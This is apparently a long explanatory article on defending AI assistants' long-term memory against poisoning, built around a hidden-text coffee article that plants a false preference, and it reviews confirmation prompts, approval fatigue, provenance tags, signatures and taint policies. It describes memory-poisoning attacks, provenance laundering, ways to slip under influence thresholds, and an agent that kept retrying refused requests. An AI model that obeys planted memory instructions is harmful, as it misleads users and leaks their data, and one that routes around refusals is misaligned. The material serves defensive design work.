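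## Asking the user to confirm each memory

Ines knows whether she prefers Ostrel grinders, but a detector can't determine that from the coffee article. One design therefore only lets the assistant propose a memory. The application shows her the exact text and its source, and stores nothing until she accepts.

In March, a box next to the summary would have shown her the sentence "Prefers Ostrel grinders", the address of the article, and buttons to save, edit or reject the entry. She would probably have rejected it, and she would have learned that something was wrong with the article.

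### What the box has to show

The application has to write the text in the confirmation box, because by then the model may be following the attacker's instructions. A misled model could ask Ines whether to save "your coffee preferences" when the memory contains something else, and she would see no reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen for agents that avoids this problem. A separate recorder supplies the details without relying on the agent's account, and the software checks again if they change after the user's review. For memory, the store would have to accept only the words Ines saw, with proof that she clicked to approve them.

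Changes and deletions need the user's confirmation too. In his 2024 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommended that users see the result and implications of a risky tool call before it runs. For a deletion, that means listing the memories about to be deleted.

Products can also involve the user later or less often:

| Design | When the user can act | If she does nothing | The Ostrel note |
|---|---|---|---|
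| Confirmation of every entry | Before the write | The software stores nothing | Ines can reject it in March |
| Notice after the fact | Just after the write | The memory stays | Ines has to open the notice and delete the note |
| Review page | Whenever she visits the page | The memory stays | It stays until she looks |
| Confirmation only when untrusted content is in the context | Before the write, in some conversations | The software stores nothing from those conversations | Ines can reject it, because the article is in the context |

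The designs differ most when the user isn't paying attention. A memory planted by an attacker stays saved if she ignores a notice or a review page, whereas the worst result of ignoring either kind of confirmation is that the assistant doesn't save something useful.

ThoughtSpot, which makes data-analysis software, has a stricter rule. According to ThoughtSpot's *Spotter personal memory*, its assistant saves personal context only when the user states it explicitly. This requires no confirmation box, but if the model decides who made the statement, it could still mistake text on a web page for the user's words.

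### Devin and Manus today

The current documentation of Devin and Manus only partly supports Rehberger's August 2025 statement on Embrace The Red that both assistants suggest memories.

Devin's maker, Cognition, did describe such a design in its early-2025 guide, *Share important context and knowledge to help Devin get onboarded*. Devin suggests entries for a store called Knowledge, and the user can edit or dismiss them. Cognition is now replacing Knowledge with skills, the same kind of stored procedure that Hermes writes. When Devin suggests a skill, it shows the full text and a button that creates a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's shared code. When users ask Devin to save a personal skill or rule, it shows them the change on a card that they approve or deny, according to Cognition's *Devin plugins and the Customize page*.

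But Devin now has a separate feature called Memory for what it learns about a user's preferences and projects. Cognition describes these notes as "saved automatically", so a false preference would be stored there without passing through the approval step. Entries could also be added to the older Knowledge store without a suggestion for the user to approve. According to Cognition's *Knowledge Onboarding*, Devin generates some entries from a repository's existing files and pulls in others from instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Someone who can change those files can therefore influence what Devin knows.

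Cognition now also makes Windsurf, which it calls Devin Desktop. In July 2026, Cognition's *Memories & Rules* still described Cascade generating and storing memories automatically, with no mention of approval. A later version no longer describes automatic memories, so the company may have dropped them.

Manus has a clearer rule, at least for Projects, its shared workspaces. According to Manus' *New*, a May 2026 announcement, the agent can propose changes to a Project's instructions, files and skills, but applies them only after approval. Manus also has a knowledge base for each user, but the help page on that feature, *What can I do when I reach the knowledge base limit?*, doesn't mention approval.

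Odin AI, a smaller vendor, comes closest to the full design. Its *Memory Settings* describes a list of pending memories, each with its content, the message that triggered it and a confidence score, which the user approves or rejects. If Ines saw from the triggering message that her request for a summary had produced a note about grinders, she would know the preference wasn't hers. But Odin AI also offers an "Auto Approve" setting, and a user who tires of the list may well turn it on.

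### What confirmation stops and what it misses

A confirmation box would have stopped Windsurf's agent from silently saving the text in Rehberger's C file, provided the developer read the box. Placing the box outside the chat also defeats delayed invocation, which makes a user's "yes" to a harmless offer look like consent to a memory, because a click on the box can't be mistaken for an answer to the offer. If the assistant asked for confirmation in the chat, the attacker could still exploit the user's reply.

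A plausible false fact is harder for users to catch, because they may not know whether it is true, as with the employee asked about her company's network. A better design would ask someone who does know. Devin's pull requests could do this for a team's procedures, since colleagues commonly review a pull request before accepting it. This would not work for consumers, who have no IT department to ask.

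Some entries are harmful only in combination. Suppose Ines approves an instruction to keep copies of her travel documents in a folder called Trips. A month later, she approves another to let anyone with the link open Trips, so that friends can see her photos. Each instruction is reasonable, but together they let anyone with the link see the copy of her passport.

Hossain and colleagues call the equivalent problem in agent actions a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a prompt about the last step looks fine. Their screen tracks what went into the file and states the combined effect above the buttons. A memory confirmation box could do something similar by showing related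 entries, but any description of the effect would be a guess, because the conversation in which the memory matters hasn't happened yet.

Background summaries pose a simpler problem, since the user may have left before the assistant can ask her to confirm them. This can be avoided by saving memories earlier. Anthropic says that Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat instead of summarising conversations after they end. Anthropic made the change to keep memory up to date for the next conversation, but it also means that Claude could ask while the user still remembers what she said.

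### How often people approve without looking

The best-known objection to confirmation is approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar prompts begin to accept them without reading. The largest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked developers for approval before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

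Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files. But these reservations seem unlikely to account for such a large gap, and the decline during a session is what we would expect from fatigue.

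People did better in a study by Hossain and colleagues, though still badly. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the screen that stated the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, since a plain log with the same facts brought the rate down to 32.5%. The remaining difference could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

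The volunteers may have been more alert because about half the requests were unsafe. The two experiments also differed in setting and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the frequency of unsafe requests matters.

Hossain and colleagues also review older research on security warnings. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt reported a more encouraging finding in 2013, that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

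Users can also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent's actions were approved automatically and 31 in which the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

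### One bad entry in a thousand

These studies all concern actions, and users would be asked to confirm memories in different circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant proposes 20 memories a week and that one in 1,000 is poisoned. The user would then see a poisoned memory once every 50 weeks on average. If she caught them as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, she would stop about one in seven, and it would take roughly seven years on average to stop the first.

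That is probably too pessimistic. Twenty prompts a week is about three a day, whereas the testers who did worst had seen at least 50 in one session. A sentence about oneself is also much easier to judge than a shell command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have an opinion on what they are reading. But they may reject a plan because they want something else, which is different from noticing an attack.

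At five seconds each, 1,000 prompts take less than an hour and a half over the 50 weeks. A bigger problem than the time is that the user may get used to clicking through routine memory prompts and do the same with the one that appears before an email is sent. Even if she reads the memory prompts poorly, she has some chance of stopping a false memory, which she doesn't have with a silent write, but that gain could disappear if she became less careful about everything else.

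### Asking less often

Designers can reduce prompts by asking only about entries that draw on outside sources. If one entry in ten did, the user in the example would see two prompts a week. All the poisoned entries would presumably be among them, so she would see about 99 harmless prompts for each bad one. This seems the most promising variant because it removes the questions she has least reason to answer, such as whether to save something she has just said.

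But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved every action separately. Others first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among those who approved each action.

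Users had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the worse result. The figures do suggest that people are reluctant to decide in advance, and that they may still approve unrequested actions when asked.

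An assistant could also ask only about instructions and save facts automatically. Some products already separate the two. Microsoft's *Fact Memory* describes a feature that applies Instructions as lasting preferences and recalls Facts only when relevant. Replit says its memories hold "useful context, not executable instructions". The distinction would help against an instruction for an agent to upload every exported file, but "Prefers Ostrel grinders" reads as a fact about Ines and still changes the advice she gets. An attacker could also rewrite many instructions as facts, for example by claiming that the user's exports are normally stored on a certain server.

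Batch review collects proposals so that the user can judge them together. Cognition suggests a weekly routine for teams that might accumulate a dozen Knowledge suggestions by Friday. On Monday morning, Devin sorts them and proposes what to add, merge or delete, and a person approves or rejects each change. Seeing the entries side by side could expose a bad combination, such as the two instructions about the Trips folder. But the reviewer may have forgotten the original conversation, and Devin's sorting gives a model another chance to be misled by the text. The assistant also can't use a good memory until someone approves it.

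### Limits, expiry and undo

Other measures assume that some bad entries will get through. For example, Rehberger proposed limiting the number of memories ChatGPT can save per request. A limit of two or three would also keep the confirmation box short enough to read, but it would do nothing against Ostrel, which needs only one memory.

A limit on the whole store is less useful for security. Manus allows Pro users 100 knowledge entries and free users 50, and advises people who reach the limit to delete the entries they need least. This keeps the store manageable, but an attacker who filled it would prevent the user from saving anything new until she deleted some entries.

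Expiry limits how long a false memory can stay in storage. If unconfirmed entries lasted 30 days, the Ostrel note would probably have expired by the time Ines needed a grinder in May. The fact that she is vegetarian would probably have expired too if she hadn't confirmed it, which is a reason to apply short limits only to entries from outside sources. The software would also have to prevent an old entry from renewing itself, because in the propagation that Yang and colleagues describe, each new copy of the attacker's content could restart the 30-day limit.

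Undo requires a record of earlier versions. Cognition keeps restorable versions of plugins that users create in its editor, and *ER-MIA* suggests that memory systems keep versions and flag conflicts instead of deleting whatever a new entry contradicts. This would protect a correct memory from an attacker who plants its opposite, and let someone recover a memory store that an injection had emptied. But Ines has to discover the false note before she can undo it, and removing it in June won't return the money she spent in May.

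*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, proposes that prompts show whether an action is recoverable and reserve the strongest warnings for actions that aren't. A user can delete a memory with a click, which makes it look safe by that test, but a designer would also have to consider the decisions made using the memory before it was deleted. The study also describes an agent that kept trying other approaches after an interviewee refused several requests. A memory system should therefore record rejected entries, or the assistant may keep proposing the same memory in different words until the user gives in.

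### What personalisation would lose

Companies that make assistants have a good argument for saving memories automatically, because people don't want to repeat themselves and can't always predict what will matter later. According to Google's *Jules gains memory!* (2025), the company's coding agent saves a user's preferences and corrections during a task so that similar tasks need less guidance. In an example from Anthropic, a user mentions once that a project deadline has moved to September, and Claude knows about the change in the next conversation without having been asked to remember it.

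With a confirmation box, Claude could still notice the new deadline and propose to save it, so the user loses less than under a ban on inferred writes. But the user might ignore the box and find a week later that Claude still has the old date. More informative prompts may also lead people to refuse more harmless requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 91.7% of harmless requests with the conventional prompt and 85.8% with the most informative screen. That difference is small and uncertain, and the study didn't involve decisions about memories.

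A product could keep most of the convenience by immediately saving what the user says about herself and asking before it saves anything from a document, web page or email. Claude would save the September deadline without asking, and Ines would still see the confirmation box about Ostrel. This requires a reliable record of whose words each entry came from.

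## Recording where each memory came from

A provenance tag is stored with a memory and records who or what the memory's content came from. If Ines's assistant had attached one to "Prefers Ostrel grinders" in March, the software could have determined in May that the preference came from a grinder company's website, not from her.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, recommends that every memory write carry the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence and a history of changes. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system called MemLineage whose tags cover much of this. For the Ostrel note, the main fields would be:

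| Field | What it records | The Ostrel note |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The user, assistant, tool or outside party that wrote the entry | Ines's assistant |
| Source | A fingerprint of the original data | The coffee article |
| Time | When the writer saved the entry | A date in March |
| Trust level | From 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) | 3, inherited from the article |
| Parents | Earlier entries that influenced this one, each with a weight from 0 to 1 | The article, with a high weight |

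The writer and the source need separate fields because the assistant wrote the note, but the claim in it came from the article.

### Tags that a model reads and tags that code enforces

The easiest way to use a tag is to show it to the model next to the memory. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* by having small language models write memories with readable notes about where the content came from. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, 29 of 30 attacks led to an unauthorised action with the notes, and 26 of 30 did without them. With Llama3-8B, all 30 attacks succeeded either way. But no attacks succeeded when the software checked a separate record of each memory's source before allowing a risky action.

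Telling the model to check sources itself doesn't seem to help either. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) gave nine open-weight models four security rules, including one to verify where recalled facts came from. The rules protected none of the models whose undefended behaviour Leong could reproduce. The planted document was disguised as a compliance memo, so the stored instruction looked like company policy.

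In the design by Xu and colleagues, the model writes the text of a memory but can't change its tag. The software fills in the source based on the channel the text arrived through, and it records a confirmation only when the user gives one in the interface. If a web page says that the user has already confirmed something, the software doesn't record that as a confirmation. The assistant can use a memory derived from outside content to look things up, but it can't send an email, make a purchase or set a new password based on that memory alone.

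The perfect score follows almost directly from this rule, because the attacks all relied on outside content and the researchers assumed that the tags were correct. When the researchers forged confirmations at a rate of 10%, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Missing tags were less dangerous, because the software gives untagged memories the lowest level of trust. With 20% of the tags missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. A company that introduced tags today could expect more legitimate actions to be blocked at first, since most of the memories it already stores probably have no reliable record of their source.

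### A genuine signature on someone else's claim

Software can protect a memory with a cryptographic signature, a code computed from the entry and a secret key. If anyone alters the entry, or writes one without the key, the signature check fails.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested signatures on a simulated company assistant that answers questions about policies such as spending limits. Attackers who could write directly to the database succeeded in 93% to 100% of the 15 scenarios. Once the assistant ignored unsigned entries, they never succeeded. But a false policy planted through the normal write path received a valid signature, and attackers who used that path still succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios.

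The forged web requests that LayerX described might also pass this check. If OpenAI's server accepted such a request as the user's own, it would presumably sign the resulting memory.

Sharma recommends changing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, but each change invalidates all earlier memories. Unless the software signed the old entries again, Ines would have to remind her assistant several times a year that she is vegetarian.

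A signature shows who wrote an entry, but a genuine author can still repeat a false claim. An assistant can do this when it summarises what it reads. Suppose Ines's assistant condenses the coffee article into notes and stores them under its own name. The signature verifies because the assistant did write the notes, but the only record of the article as their source may be gone.

Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. In their example, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the assistant's memory records it as the user's own workflow. The rewriting removes any suspicious command, so a filter has little left to detect, and makes the claim look more authoritative than it did on the page.

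The researchers measured how often stored memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something similar. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary office and banking tasks with injected ones, the rate was 96% to 100% for six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of the memories misrepresented their source in this way, but only 8% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. A test that counted only harmful actions would have made that memory store seem mostly unaffected.

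These rates come from a prompt that asked for helpful memories and did not ask the models to track sources. A commercial product may use a better prompt. But with better wording alone, the model would still control the tag, and the readable notes had already failed to stop the attacks.

### How MemLineage follows a claim through rewrites

MemLineage tries to keep the article's label attached however often the assistant rewrites its content. Each writer signs its entries, and the signature covers every field of the tag, so an intruder can't change a trust level from 3 to 0 undetected. It also adds a fingerprint of each entry to an append-only log. When it deletes a memory, it keeps the fingerprint and adds a deletion marker with the reason, so nobody can secretly remove an entry from the history.

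The system then links the entries in a graph. An edge runs from entry p to entry c if p was in the model's context when the assistant wrote c. The edge has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. The trust level of the new entry is:

trust(c) = max over all parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Higher numbers mean less trust, so the rule gives c the label of its least trusted parent among those whose weight exceeds τ.

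Suppose the Ostrel note has two parents, the article (trust level 3, weight 0.9) and Ines's request for a summary (trust level 0, weight 0.4). Both weights are above τ = 0.30, so both edges count and the note gets the larger trust level, 3. If the article's weight were 0.2, its edge would not count and the note would get level 0, the same as something Ines said herself.

Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label survives any number of rewrites and sessions if every edge on the path has a weight above τ, since each such edge passes the label to the next entry. In practice, this guarantee depends on the weights staying above τ.

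To illustrate this, they assume that the estimated influence falls with each rewrite. The weight of the k-th edge is w_k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1), which gives:

| Rewrite | Weight of the edge | Label with τ = 0.30 | Label with τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 | 0.63 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 3 | 0.44 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | 0.31 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | 0.22 | Trusted | Untrusted |

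With a threshold of 0.30, the system loses the label at the fifth rewrite, and anything the assistant later derives from that entry alone starts out as trusted. A threshold of 0.10 keeps the label. Any value below about 0.216 would also work, but 0.10 was the highest tested value that kept the label through five rewrites. Raising the threshold makes the system more permissive because it then ignores more edges. A developer who tested only one rewrite could choose 0.50 and see no problem.

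The labels take effect when the assistant tries to do something sensitive, such as transfer money. The software finds the memories that the tool call's arguments draw on and checks their labels. If a memory is untrusted, the software can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the memory and let the model try again. It can also replace a suspicious argument with one from a trusted source. For example, a rule might let a verified bill, but not a web page, determine who receives a payment.

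### Tests with a fixed script

Ouyang and Hou's main test used a scripted attacker and a simulated agent, so each attack always had the same result:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry from an unregistered writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| An entry planted through an accepted write path | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Untrusted text that the assistant rewrites and signs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

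This confirms that the mechanism works as designed against attacks that don't adapt to it, but doesn't give a success rate for real conversations. The test also gave every parent a weight of 1, so it left out the hard problem of determining how much each one had influenced the new entry.

Another experiment tested a similar attack on hosted models. An assistant summarised an outside company's document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. GPT-5.2 never attempted it. With MemLineage, the action never went through, but the samples are too small to rule out a substantial failure rate, which could be up to about 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

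The final test used six pairs of banking tasks from AgentDojo. In each pair, the user asked for something legitimate and an attacker tried to divert the agent. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex in only one pair, so Ouyang and Hou created a deliberately vulnerable version that treated records in tool outputs as trusted instructions. Against this version, the attacker succeeded in all six pairs without MemLineage and in none with it.

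AgentDojo has no long-term memory, so these results concern the check on actions more than the tracking of memories. The researchers also used the benchmark's correct answers to tell the software which bill details to trust. A bank's assistant would have to get that information from a reliable connection to the bank's systems.

Blocking the attacker didn't always help the user. When the software refused suspicious calls, the vulnerable agent completed only two of the six legitimate tasks, the same number as without a defence. The agent completed four when the software could replace the attacker's values with trusted ones.

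The extra processing is unlikely to deter developers. Storing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, not counting any model call to estimate the weights.

### Deciding what influenced what

MemLineage's simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context. It misses no parent that the software has a record of, but it also produces false ones. Suppose Ines mentions that she drinks decaf while the coffee article is in the conversation. The decaf note would inherit the article's untrusted label even though the words were hers, an error called over-tainting. If she later asked the assistant to order her usual coffee, the software might refuse or ask her to confirm.

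A second method asks another language model to score how much each parent influenced the new entry. A good judge would recognize that the article had no influence on the decaf note. But the judge has to read the attacker's text to score it, so the attacker can try to manipulate the judge through that text. Ouyang and Hou pass the text as quoted data, tell the judge not to follow it, and cut each candidate to 2,000 characters. The cut leaves less room for manipulation, but it also hides any influence from the rest of a long entry.

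A third method would use attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly it draws on each part of its input. This method requires access to the model's internals, and Ouyang and Hou left its evaluation to later work.

They also scripted the judge's scores, so their results don't show how accurately a real model would assign them. A real judge may well have the same difficulty with mixed sources that Dash and colleagues found in agents. Xu and colleagues tried to infer a memory's source from its text, but a strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through.

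Underestimating a parent's influence is particularly dangerous because MemLineage treats a new entry as trusted by default if no parent has a weight above τ. Ouyang and Hou show several ways to exploit this. An assistant may write an entry without declaring the untrusted parent when the software has no recent retrieval from which to infer one. Or the attacker may keep the planted text's share of influence low, for example at a weight of 0.20 when the threshold is 0.30. The decay over five rewrites also brings the weight below the threshold, without any further effort from the attacker.

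Even a failed connection could remove the untrusted label. When the software can't reach the judge, it assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe choice, but under their rule a weight below the threshold removes the label.

Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests. One setting blocks any sensitive action that relies on a memory without parents. It also blocked a legitimate email that the user had dictated an instruction to send, because a memory that comes straight from the user has no parents either. The software would need to record her message as a trusted parent or ask her again.

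### Mixed entries and pasted text

An assistant may combine several sources in one memory, such as "Drinks decaf and prefers Ostrel grinders". MemLineage gives an entry a single trust level, so the whole sentence becomes untrusted. Xu and colleagues apply their rule to each claim separately:

authority of a claim ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support it

The decaf half would keep the authority of Ines's own message, and the grinder half would have only the article's. To do this, the software has to work out which source supports which claim. Xu and colleagues simplify this by focusing on details that become arguments of a tool call, such as an account number, a file or a recipient. A program can often match these exactly. If several sources might match, the software uses the least trusted one. A vague preference is harder to match, so it would help to store each fact as a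 separate entry from the start.

Over-tainting can also happen when an assistant acts. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 tasks involving payments, emails, files and requests to outside services, in which trusted information and an attacker's text appeared together. A rule that refused every sensitive action whenever the context contained untrusted text blocked all 13. When the software instead checked the source of each argument in an action, it still rejected all the attacker's values, but the user got a useful result in 9 tasks.

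Pasted text causes the opposite error. If Ines copies the article into her message instead of giving the assistant a link, the text arrives through the channel reserved for the user, and a tag based on the channel would record the hidden advertisement as hers. The application could detect the paste and label that part of the message as coming from an unknown source, but people also paste their own notes, which the assistant would then treat as untrusted. Asking the user about a pasted passage only when the assistant is about to save something from it would limit the nuisance.

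### When the memory only shapes an answer

Even if the note had been tagged correctly, the assistant could still have put Ostrel at the top of the list when Ines asked in May which grinder to buy. MemLineage deliberately lets an assistant use untrusted memories in its answers, and Xu and colleagues likewise allow outside content to support reading and looking things up.

The tag would help more if she asked the assistant to place the order. The software could then trace the choice of product to the coffee article and show her that connection in the approval box.

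To protect answers, the rule would have to depend on a memory's content as well as its source. A coffee company's article may be a reasonable source on how long beans stay fresh, but not on what Ines prefers. The software could store a preference of hers only if one of her own messages supports it. That would have stopped the Ostrel note in March, but a model would probably have to identify which sentences are preferences, and it could make mistakes.

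### Watching the logs and outvoting the memory

If tags are hard to maintain, developers might try to recognise a poisoned memory from the agent's behaviour. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examined whether a log of tool calls is enough to do this. When an agent could get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, the log showed the agent reading a memory before it sent the data out. This held in all 289 successful attacks that met the conditions.

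But harmless emails that use memory leave the same pattern. Across 13 models, a detector based on this pattern wrongly flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were attacks, at most about 4% of the alarms would be real. Leong had recommended the pattern as a first filter but has withdrawn that recommendation.

The log may not show the retrieval. Some products insert memories into the prompt automatically, as ChatGPT did in 2024, so the model makes no tool call to read them. Leong notes that standard monitoring tools can record this kind of retrieval if the developer turns that feature on. The log would then show that the assistant used the grinder note, but the developer would still need a record from March to learn where the note came from.

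Sharma tries to limit the influence of a bad memory without identifying it. The system retrieves 20 signed memories, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times, and a judge labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The most common label wins. If one of the 20 memories is false, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 1/4. The probability that it appears in at least three of the five draws is:

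10 × (1/4)³ × (3/4)² + 5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is an upper limit on the attacker's chance of winning the vote, assuming the judge labels the answers correctly. It rises to 40% if the attacker plants two entries and 68% if they plant three. In the test closest to real use, the assistant wrote the false memory itself after a conversation with the attacker. The attack succeeded in 65.3% of trials without the defence and 5.3% with it. The defence requires ten model calls per question instead of one.

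Voting suits company policies better than personal facts. If only one of the 20 memories mentions that Ines is vegetarian, that memory will appear in a majority of the draws as rarely as a single false one would, so the assistant would usually answer as though it didn't know she was vegetarian. It is also unclear how a judge could tell that a recommendation for an Ostrel grinder was malicious.

### Finding everything one document caused

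Tags also help after someone discovers an attack. Suppose Ines learns in June that the coffee article contained hidden text. Without a record of sources, she would have to read through her saved memories and guess which to delete. With MemLineage's fields, the software could find every entry that came from the article, then follow the edges to the entries that the assistant derived from those. This would catch much of the propagation that Yang and colleagues describe.

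Ouyang and Hou use the graph to block actions and don't test it for clean-up. The same errors in the weights would affect clean-up too. If an edge is missing, part of the attack stays in the store. If every memory in the context counts as a parent, the search could also return the decaf note and many other innocent entries. Quarantining the results for Ines to review would therefore be better than deleting them all immediately. For a mixed entry, the assistant could write a new version from the trusted parents alone.

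The fingerprint of the source changes completely if a single character of the page changes, so Ostrel could serve each visitor a slightly different article and make the copies look unrelated. A useful tag would also include the web address, although an attacker can vary that too.

A company that cleans its agent's memory also has to remove the document from the agent's other sources, or the agent can still read it. In the study that tested the four security rules, Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall stored facts. Three hosted models found the attacker's instruction again in the original document collection and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

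Ines could do her own clean-up only if her assistant showed her the tags. Odin AI's list of pending memories and OpenAI's "Sources" list each provide part of this. To clean up, she would need to start from the coffee article and see every memory it had influenced.

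## Separating the privileges of memory and tools

Provenance tags help only if the software can tell which sources influenced an entry. A cruder design takes away some of the assistant's powers if the conversation has contained any untrusted text. This is a form of privilege separation, which means giving components different permissions so that an attacker who misleads one doesn't gain the powers of all. In March, Ines's assistant had to read the coffee article, but it didn't need to be able to save memories at the same time.

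A designer could separate these powers in several places:

| Separation | Effect on the Ostrel note | What Ines loses |
|---|---|---|
| No memory writes once untrusted text is in the conversation | The software refuses to save it | The assistant can't remember anything from that conversation, including her own remarks |
| A memory writer that sees only the user's messages | The writer never sees the article | The assistant forgets its own suggestions and facts from documents |
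| Typed fields in place of free text | The store may have no field for it | The assistant can't remember anything the designer didn't foresee |
| No sensitive tools once an untrusted memory is in the conversation | It can bias advice, but the assistant can't place an order | The assistant can't act for her in any conversation that uses such a memory |
| A mode without memory | The assistant can't save or use it | She gets no personalisation in that mode |

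A memory writer that receives only the user's messages would also defeat delayed invocation, because its input would show only Ines accepting an offer of brewing tips. But it would have nothing useful to save when she answers "yes, the second one" to a sensible question, because it wouldn't receive the question. It would also still receive the hidden text if she pasted the article into her message.

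A typed field accepts only a certain kind of value. For example, a field for diet might allow "none", "vegetarian" or "vegan". An attacker could still set the wrong diet, but couldn't store an instruction to upload files. The protection is weaker for a field such as "favourite brands", which has to accept almost any name, including Ostrel.

### A policy with two labels

Das and colleagues combine several of these ideas in what they call the provable policy. It is a simple case of information-flow control, in which rules attach trust or secrecy labels to data and block actions according to the labels. Every conversation and every memory is either clean or tainted, and each conversation starts clean. For an email assistant, the rules are:

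| Event | If the conversation is clean | If it is already tainted |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the inbox | It becomes tainted | It stays tainted |
| The software retrieves a clean memory | It stays clean | It stays tainted |
| The software retrieves a tainted memory | It becomes tainted | It stays tainted |
| The assistant saves a memory | The memory is clean | The memory is tainted |
| The assistant tries to send, reply to or forward an email | The software allows it | The software blocks it |

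A tainted conversation stays tainted, whereas Gemini's restriction ended with the turn. Memories also keep their labels permanently. The software assigns the labels without evaluating the content, so an attacker can't avoid them by rewording it.

Suppose an attacker emailed Ines in March with a hidden instruction to forward anything she says about money. Her assistant read the inbox and saved the instruction, so the memory is tainted. In April she starts a new conversation about her tax return:

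| Step | Label of the conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ines gives her income and asks what she can deduct | Clean | The software looks for relevant memories |
| 2. The software retrieves the planted memory | Tainted | The model reads the attacker's instruction |
| 3. The model tries to email her message to the attacker | Tainted | The software blocks the email |
| 4. The model answers her question | Tainted | Ines gets her answer |
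| 5. Ines asks the assistant to email the figures to her accountant | Tainted | The software blocks this email too |

The policy can't distinguish the user's request in the fifth step from the attacker's in the third. Opening a new conversation won't help if the software retrieves the same memory. A harmless memory from an email, such as her sister's new phone number, would also taint the conversation. If the assistant loads its whole memory list into every conversation, a single tainted entry would stop it from sending email in any of them. She would have to send the email herself or have a way to override the block.

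### Four defences and the tasks they break

Das and colleagues tested this policy and three simpler defences on their simulated email assistant, Trojan Hippo Bench. They ran the automated search for effective attack emails separately for each defence, so the attacks could adapt to it.

One of the simpler defences stores only the user's messages and drops the assistant's replies, which may repeat text from an attacker's email. Another lets the assistant save memories until it opens the inbox, then saves nothing for the rest of the session. A third limits each memory to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of successful attack emails in a small sample. This limit should cut off part of the attack or split it, so the software might retrieve the words about tax without the instruction to forward the message.

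The table shows how often attacks still succeeded after 100 harmless sessions, first for Gemini 3.1 Pro and then for GPT-5-mini.

| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Searchable archive | Recent history | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store only user messages | Not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| No writes after reading the inbox | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Recalling facts from a session that opened the inbox, or using them in a reply |
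| 80-character limit | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not applicable | No single task, but memories lose detail |
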